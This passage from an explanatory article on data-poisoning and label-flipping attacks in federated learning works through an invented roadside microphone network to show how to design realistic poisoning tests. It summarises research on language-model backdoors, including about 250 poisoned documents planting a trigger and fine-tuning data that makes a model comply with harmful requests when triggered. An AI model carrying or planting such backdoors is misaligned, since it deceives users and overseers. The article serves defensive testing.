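This argument is weaker for substations, which may run unattended on identical equipment from one manufacturer. A single flaw in that equipment could let an attacker control several clients at once. Mislabelling also doesn't require control of the whole organisation. An employee who records diagnoses, or a faulty script that converts them into labels, could mislabel one class at one hospital without any change to its federated learning software.

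### Attacks on one class

Both large-scale studies used untargeted attacks, so they don't show how many clients an attacker needs to make a model classify 7s as 1s. If every client has the same mixture of digits, an attacker with 0.1% of the clients holds 0.1% of the 7s, and relabelling them should have almost no effect. But an attacker's share of a rare class can be far higher than its share of the clients.

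Suppose a million phones train a model to recognise sounds, and only 500 of them have recorded a certain alarm. An attacker with 0.1% of the phones has 1,000. If each of the attacker's phones contributes as many recordings of the alarm as each honest phone does, but mislabels them, two-thirds of the alarm's labels will be false. Capping the data per client wouldn't help, because each of the attacker's phones needs only a few recordings. The attack could still fail if the server picks so few of these phones that the model hardly learns about the alarm at all. Neither *Back to the Drawing Board* nor the StackOverflow test covers this case.

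If twelve hospitals train a model together, a hospital that treats most of the patients with a rare disease may supply most of that disease's labels, even though it is only 8% of the clients.

*Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* comes closer to the targeted case, because it tests backdoors with 1% to 10% of clients malicious. The simulated system had 100 clients and picked ten at random in each round. Earlier experiments often placed a fixed number of attackers in every round, which gives attackers much more influence than random selection would. An attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 clients to have four or more among the ten picked in 99% of rounds.

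With random selection, uneven data and unreliable connections, the backdoors became weaker and less steady. On Texas100, a tabular dataset, one attack stayed effective while three others had little success at any share. Several attacks still had high success rates on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. Realistic conditions therefore reduced the threat without removing it. However, even 1% is ten times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for false data.

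In central training, an attacker may not need to control any clients. Many companies pay outside suppliers to label their data, and someone who controls the supplier can change every label in a class. If the supplier sends all the examples of an unusual class to one specialist, that person may be able to do the same. Public datasets create a similar risk. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and saved models could make AI coding agents run an attacker's code. Anyone who trains on a poisoned dataset takes in all of the poison, however many other people use it.

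### When a fixed number is enough

Percentages can also understate the risk because some attacks need about the same number of poisoned examples however much clean data there is. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) showed this for backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, using proportionally more text for the larger models. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. If the backdoor worked, the model would produce gibberish after the trigger phrase and write normally otherwise.

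The experiment used 72 models, three for each of 24 combinations of settings. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but added poisoned examples in which it complied whenever a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

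The probable reason clean data didn't dilute the backdoor is that, as with the white square on MNIST, no clean example contains the trigger, so none contradicts the poisoned ones. Flipping labels from 7 to 1 is different because every correctly labelled 7 counts against the flips, and the number needed for a majority grows with the dataset. With ten times as many 7s as MNIST has, 250 flips would be 0.4% of the class.

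If a small group of images, such as the crossed 7s, stays the same size as the dataset grows, a fixed number of flips within that group could be enough. With 100 crossed 7s, 51 flips mislabel a majority of them, whether the dataset has 60,000 images or 60 million. The result for language models therefore supports reporting the number of poisoned examples as well as the percentage, but it doesn't mean that 250 false labels can flip any class.

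The study by Souly and colleagues is also limited as evidence about language models, because it didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the full training that companies give a model before release. In a separate experiment, more training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. More complicated behaviour might need more poisoned examples, and the largest model in the study is small by current standards.

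An attacker could probably place 250 documents in a training set. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one public training dataset. That 0.27% is more than a thousand times the poisoned share of their largest model's training data.

### Poisoning outside the laboratory

The best-known real case is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from conversations on Twitter. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) describes it as data poisoning by a coordinated group of users. The system accepted whatever people sent it as training data, so the group didn't need to break into anything.

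Two campaigns from 2026 rely on the same openness. Poison Fountain, which began in January, gives website owners links to faulty code that they can hide in their pages for AI companies' crawlers to find. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, notes that the companies may be able to filter it out, and reports no model that it has damaged. In August, AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported on a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that posts false stories for AI systems to pick up. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated the group's claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This doesn't show that anyone poisoned a model's training data, because a search summary can copy a false claim from a page it has just retrieved.

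None of these cases involves a classifier that learned to confuse one class with another. An attack that caused this would be hard to notice from overall accuracy, and a company that found one would have little reason to publish it, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen.

Surveys suggest that poisoning is common, but they are hard to interpret. In a survey of 3,001 people who work in information security in Britain and the United States, 26% said their organisation had experienced AI data poisoning in the past year, compared with 19% for ransomware (Muncaster, 2025, *The state of information security report 2025*). It would be surprising if poisoning were really more common. Victims notice ransomware because their files are locked and they receive a demand for money, while poisoning can go unnoticed even by people who look for it. Respondents may have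 counted suspected attacks, or any bad data in an AI system. The company that commissioned the survey sells software for managing security and compliance. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *A Quarter of UK and US Firms Suffer Data Poisoning Attacks*, 86% of the respondents felt prepared to defend against data poisoning.

Other surveys measure what people fear. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) cites one in which 28 organisations were more worried about poisoning than about any other attack on machine learning. Darktrace, another security vendor, gave respondents a larger list of concerns about AI in its survey *The Attack Surface*. Of those respondents, 34% chose risks to a model's integrity, such as poisoning, and 61% chose the exposure of sensitive data. The two surveys offered different choices, so they don't show that people have become less worried about poisoning.

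Knowing how much training data outsiders can change helps experimenters choose a realistic share for the attacker. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who work with AI about access to their systems. They found that poisoning is possible in practice, but that researchers tend to assume the attacker can alter an unrealistically large part of the training data. They give the example of a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the data, which is too little for most published attacks. But if the source class is rare, that 1% could include all of its examples.

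## Designing a test that supports a claim about a real system

To support a claim about a deployed system, a tester has to specify who the attacker is, which labels the attacker can change, and which error would do harm. A digit experiment doesn't provide these details, so the tester has to get them from the system itself. The example below and its numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any network in which one device has most of the data for a rare class.

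### An invented network of microphones

A city bans trucks from some streets at night and wants to detect them by sound. It has 60 roadside nodes, each with a microphone, a small computer and a camera. The camera software labels every sound clip as a car, van, truck, bus or motorcycle, so that the city can later install cheaper nodes without cameras. The nodes keep their clips and train a shared model by federated averaging, and all of them take part in every round. Together they have 12,000 training clips, 360 of them trucks. The city held out another 2,400 clips for testing, 72 of them trucks. It wants to know whether someone who takes over a single node could make the model classify trucks as cars.

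One node stands near a freight depot and records 40% of all the trucks. A second busy node records another 15%.

| Compromised nodes | Share of nodes | Trucks relabelled as cars | Share of training clips | Source-class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One node, if trucks were spread evenly | 1.7% | 6 | 0.05% | 1.7% |
| The depot node | 1.7% | 144 | 1.2% | 40% |
| The depot node and the second node | 3.3% | 198 | 1.65% | 55% |

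Suppose the city relied on a digit experiment with IID data and the same share of malicious clients. Each of 60 clients would have 1,000 MNIST images, and one client would relabel its 7s as 1s. This would affect about 104 images, or 1.7% of all the 7s. The wrong labels would not affect a model that follows the majority label, and even a model that memorised its training labels would misclassify fewer than 2% of new 7s as a result, so the city would conclude that one compromised node is harmless.

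This prediction fails because dividing data at random makes a client's share of every class about equal to its share of the clients. At the depot, the share of trucks is 24 times the share of clients. With 40% of the trucks relabelled, a model that memorises could have an attack success rate (ASR) of about 40%. A model that follows the majority would still classify most trucks correctly, but would misclassify clips that already had more than a one-in-six chance of being a car. With both nodes compromised, most truck labels are false, so under the majority rule nearly all trucks should pass as cars. These predictions assume training on pooled data, and federated averaging may behave differently, so the city has to run the test.

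Using the real data but choosing the compromised node at random would hardly help. The 60 nodes hold an average of 1.7% of the trucks each, the same as in the IID experiment. Ten repeats, each with a newly chosen node, would have an 85% chance of never testing the depot node.

### What 72 trucks can show

Trucks are 3% of the test clips, so the attack can lower overall accuracy by at most 3 points if the other classes don't change. If the attack caused the model to misclassify an extra 40% of trucks, overall accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. That is about the margin of error for an accuracy of 90% measured on 2,400 clips, so the city can't rely on overall accuracy to detect the attack.

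The ASR is imprecise too. With 72 trucks, an ASR of 50% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. If the model classified 29 of the 72 as cars, the interval would run from 29% to 52%, which would show a clear effect but not whether the model would misclassify most trucks as cars. If it classified none as cars, the true rate could still be as high as 4%.

The city can get a more precise answer without recording more trucks. It can divide the 432 it has into six groups of 72 and train six models, each with a different group held out, so that every truck is tested once by a model that hasn't trained on it. The margin of error at 50% falls to about 5 points, although the true uncertainty will be somewhat larger because the six models share much of their training data. Clips of the same truck have to stay in the same group, or a model could recognise a truck from its training data.

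### Who can change which labels

The test should start with a list of people and the labels each could alter. For network intrusion detection, Muallem and colleagues describe an attacker who is either an insider or a participant compromised through a supplier. Someone has tampered with this attacker's labelling process, and the attacker doesn't need to know how the federated system works. In the city, a technician with a key to one roadside cabinet could change one node's labels, while the company that supplies the camera software could change the labels on all 60, so a test with one compromised node supports a claim about the technician only.

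The list should also record what each person can see. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* argues that attacks designed from the honest clients' updates are impractical, partly because the attacker would have to wait for the slowest honest client and might then miss the deadline for sending its own update. An attacker who controls two nodes could reasonably combine the information from both.

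### Rebuilding the network

If every clip is still tagged with the node that recorded it, reproducing the real division of data takes almost no work. If the tags are gone, the experimenter has to simulate an uneven division, and the choice of method affects the results. Khan and colleagues compared the Dirichlet method with another common method, FCJ. FCJ gives each client mostly one class, but clients with the same main class get nearly identical data, and all clients get about the same amount. Papers would call both methods' divisions non-IID, but under the same attack on Fashion-MNIST, a server using the trimmed mean reached 75% accuracy at the most uneven FCJ setting and 59% at the most uneven Dirichlet setting.

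FCJ would also rule out the city's problem from the start. With five classes and 60 nodes, it would make a group of 12 nodes that mostly record trucks and spread the trucks evenly across the group, so no node could have much more than 8% of them.

Before training anything, the experimenter can calculate each node's share of each class. That makes 300 numbers for the city, and a spreadsheet is enough to find the largest. The largest shares show which nodes to compromise in the test and which classes are at risk. A flip from car to truck, for example, could get innocent drivers fined, but if cars are common everywhere, no single node will hold a large share of them.

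The experimenter should save the list of test clips instead of generating it again later. Perifanis and Pavlidis rebuilt their test set by repeating a random split with a different seed, so 80% of its images had been in the model's original training data. A saved list would have prevented this overlap. They reported it themselves, and their runs remain comparable with one another.

### The background rate and the choice of pairs

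Some trucks sound like cars, so a model trained on honest labels will misclassify a few. To measure how many, the city needs several runs without an attack, using the same nodes and training settings. If nine of the 72 trucks already pass as cars and the attack raises the number to 29 (40% of the trucks), the attack is responsible for 20 of them (28% of the trucks).

Five classes allow 20 single flips, but the city is worried about trucks that escape the ban, which leaves four: truck to car, van, bus or motorcycle. It should test all of these that an attacker might plausibly want, because there is no safe way to pick the worst one in advance. Confusions in a clean model predicted vulnerability badly in earlier experiments, so truck to bus might not be easier than truck to car, even though trucks sound more like buses. With only 72 test trucks, the highest of four scores will be somewhat too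 high by chance. The city can check that score by repeating the flip with new random seeds and, if possible, new trucks.

### Stronger and adaptive attacks

Someone who controls a node's computer can do more than change labels. The simplest stronger attacks are to keep the false labels and either multiply the resulting update or train on the relabelled trucks several times per round. Testing these takes little programming and shows whether the result depends on the attacker running the standard software honestly.

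To claim that a defence protects it, the city has to test that defence against an adaptive attack. The experimenter has to take the rule the server uses to accept or reject updates and look for the most harmful update that would pass. Khan and colleagues tried their attack on FLDetector with 32 combinations of dataset, training method and number of attackers, and at least some attackers escaped detection in 30. In the other two, FLDetector caught every attacker but also removed 21% and 37% of the honest clients.

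The run with the defence but no attackers is especially important here because the depot node is unusual even when it is honest. A defence that discarded its updates would exclude 40% of the trucks from training and so cause some of the damage an attacker would.

Other defences use up scarce data. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave FLTrust 100 trusted examples per class. For the city, that would be nearly a quarter of all its truck clips. They drew these examples from the same collection as their test set, which they acknowledge favours the defence. If the city's trusted clips all came from quiet streets, the depot's honest updates might look suspicious.

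### Results by class and by node

Khan and colleagues show how much overall accuracy can differ from the average over classes. They removed 90% of the CIFAR-10 images from every class but one. Without an attack, overall accuracy was 68%, close to the 71% they had reached with balanced data, but the average over the ten classes was only 52%. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48%, which looks better than the 43% for balanced data under the same attack, but the average over classes was 27%. The large class remained fairly accurate, so overall accuracy understated the damage to the others.

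They also measured accuracy separately for each client on FEMNIST, the handwriting collection sorted by writer. Under attack, the shared model's accuracy was 66%, but accuracy for most clients was lower. Only 4% of the defence papers they surveyed reported results for individual clients.

For the city, results by node could change how the score should be interpreted. All 144 false labels come from the depot, which has its own echoes and background noise. A flexible model might learn to label trucks there as cars and still recognise trucks everywhere else. If 29 of the 72 test trucks came from the depot and the model misclassified all of those but no others, the ASR would be 40%, the same as if it misclassified two trucks in five at every location. In the first case the ban would fail on one street, and in the second it would be weaker across the city. Reporting the depot separately would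 distinguish the two cases, though with margins of error of up to 18 percentage points for its 29 trucks and 15 for the other 43.

The repeats should keep the compromised node fixed and change the random seed, to measure how much training varies. Ten runs would be reasonable. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* recommends averaging each run's score over the last 10% of rounds and reporting how much the score varied over those rounds.

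### Replaying the recordings in order

A random split treats all the clips as if they had arrived at once. In a working system, the attack starts on some date and the city retrains its model from time to time. Suppose the 360 trucks arrived evenly over 12 weeks, 30 a week, including 12 at the depot. If the attacker takes over the depot node at the start of week 7, it will have relabelled 72 trucks by the end of week 12, or 20% of the total. If the city trains only on the latest four weeks to keep up with changes in traffic, the relabelled share will be twice as high, 40%, by the end of week 10.

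To test this, the experimenter trains the model each week on the recordings available at the time and tests it on the following week's recordings. Each weekly test has only about 30 trucks, so its margin of error is 18 points at an ASR of 50%. Combining several weeks gives a more precise estimate but makes it harder to tell when the attack took effect.

The replay can also show how quickly the model recovers. Dao and colleagues measure a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds for which its ASR stays above 50% after the attack stops. The city could start the same count on the day it repairs the node. The false labels leave the training data four weeks after the repair if the city uses a four-week window, but they stay until someone removes them if it keeps all its recordings.

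The obvious repair is to retrain without the false labels, and the city should compare any more complicated method with that. FedRecover, for example, stores every client's past updates and uses them to estimate how training would have gone without the attackers. Khan and colleagues tested it on FEMNIST, where it reached about 76% accuracy using 40 rounds of real client updates. Training from scratch for 40 rounds reached about 80%. Storing the updates from one slow training run on MNIST took about 200 gigabytes.

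### Costs, and what to drop

Computing is probably the smaller part of the work. The test needs ten clean runs and, for each of four pairs, ten runs with one node compromised and ten with two, which makes 90. Repeating them with a defence and adding 20 runs of an adaptive attack brings the total to 200. Perifanis and Pavlidis trained only the last layer of their network in 12 seconds a run, on about as many sketches as the city has clips, so 200 runs at that speed would take 40 minutes. Training their whole network took 57 minutes for 15 passes through 40,000 images, which suggests about two and a half days for 200 runs on 12,000 clips. Training only the last layer limits what an attacker can change, so the city could use the fast version to find the most dangerous settings and then train the whole network for those.

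The table gives rough costs for the invented network and the smallest version of each step that would still be useful.

| Step | Main cost | If trucks or time are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| List who can change which labels | A few hours with the people who install and run the nodes | Keep |
| Reproduce the division of data | A node number for every clip | Keep |
| Measure the background rate | 10 training runs | Keep |
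| Test plausible pairs | 20 runs per pair | Test only truck to car |
| Add a stronger attack | A day or two of programming | Try one enlarged update |
| Add an adaptive attack | Days or weeks of expert work | Drop if making no claim about a defence |
| Report by class and node | Almost nothing after the runs | Keep, and give counts as well as percentages |
| Replay in time order | Months of dated recordings | Drop, and limit the claim to a model trained once |

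The time-ordered replay is the first step to drop when trucks are scarce, because it divides them into small weekly tests and can't be combined with the six-group method, which mixes early and late recordings. Dropping a step narrows the claim that the test can support. For example, a city that tests only flipping truck labels to car can't claim that trucks won't be classified as buses.

The full test isn't worth running with only ten test trucks, because the margin of error at 50% is about 31 points and only a near-total failure would be clear. The city would do better to calculate the source-class shares, see that one node supplies 40% of the truck labels, and have someone check a sample of that node's clips by eye.

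### Where digits still help

Digits are good for checking code because the experimenter knows roughly what the answer should be. If nobody flips any labels, a decent model should classify almost no 7s as 1s. If every 7 in the training data is labelled 1, it should classify nearly all of them as 1s, and overall accuracy should fall by about ten points. Any other result probably means a bug. Dao and colleagues found such bugs in published work on two backdoor attacks. One attack used the same data to train the poison and to test it. The code for the other miscalculated distances inside a defence, which made the defence much worse at detecting the attack.

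The city can also run a digit experiment with the data distributed as it is in its own network. It would take 12,000 MNIST images, including only 360 7s, divide them among 60 clients, and give 144 of the 7s to one client. This takes no more work than the IID version and includes the concentration that the IID version left out. MNIST has 1,028 test images of 7s, so the ASR would be far more precise than with 72 trucks. The experiment still would not test anything about how trucks sound, but if a defence removes the honest client with 144 7s, the city can reject that defence before running anything on its recordings.

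Simple drawings also work well for teaching. Perifanis and Pavlidis prepared their sketch experiment for a summer school, which included a live session where participants drew shapes on their own devices and trained a shared model. Some participants then deliberately mislabelled one class to see whether the model would pick up the error. Perifanis and Pavlidis expected a single participant doing this to have little effect while others drew the same shape correctly. They reported no measurements from the session because they couldn't control who took part or what people drew.

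### Datasets and benchmarks between digits and field data

Some public datasets are already divided by the person who produced the data, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent the differences between clients. The best known is FEMNIST, part of a collection described in *LEAF* (2018). The table compares it with three text datasets that researchers have used in poisoning or backdoor experiments.

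| Dataset | Each client is | Clients | Average examples per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | a writer | 3,550 | 227 |
| Sentiment140 | a user | 660,120 | 2.4 |
| Reddit | a user | 83,293 | 247 |
| StackOverflow | a user | 342,477 | 397 |
| The invented network | a microphone | 60 | 200 |

FEMNIST is a sensible next step after MNIST because people's handwriting differs, and those differences were enough to defeat FLDetector. However, it can't reproduce the depot. Its 62 classes average about 13,000 images each, so a writer with 227 images would hold less than 2% of an average class even if all of them showed the same character. An experimenter who wants one client to dominate a class has to rearrange the data, which gives up the natural division by writer.

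*Towards Personalized Federated Learning* (2021), a survey, notes that the LEAF datasets don't fully reflect how data differ between clients in practice, because they extend public datasets collected for centralized training. It adds that the few datasets from real federated settings are often small. *FedAIoT* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) addresses part of this with eight datasets recorded by a wide range of connected devices. For a sensor network, these are closer to field data than handwriting or forum posts are. *FedAIoT* is a general federated learning benchmark, so the experimenter would have to add the attack.

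Shared poisoning benchmarks make results comparable, but not necessarily realistic. *SoK* covers 2,040 combinations but uses only MNIST and CIFAR-10, divided either evenly or by a Dirichlet distribution. Label flipping had an average attack success rate of 26.6% on MNIST and 9.1% on CIFAR-10, so the easier dataset looked more vulnerable. Those averages cover all the defences, including ones that performed badly, so they don't measure the risk to an undefended system.

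*BackFed*, the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, includes FEMNIST, Sentiment140 and Reddit. The extra datasets are useful because a defence that helps on one dataset may not help on another. Against a backdoor triggered by unusual images, Krum lowered the attack success rate from 46.6% to 32.5% on CIFAR-10, but on FEMNIST the rate was 96.5% with Krum and 91.6% without it. The software behind *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* also covers tabular data and unreliable connections. It includes a label-flipping attack, but the paper reports results only for backdoors.

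The city could use any of the three poisoning benchmarks to check that its chosen defence works outside the paper that introduced it. None of them includes results for a single targeted flip on sensor recordings, so the city would have to run that test on its own clips.
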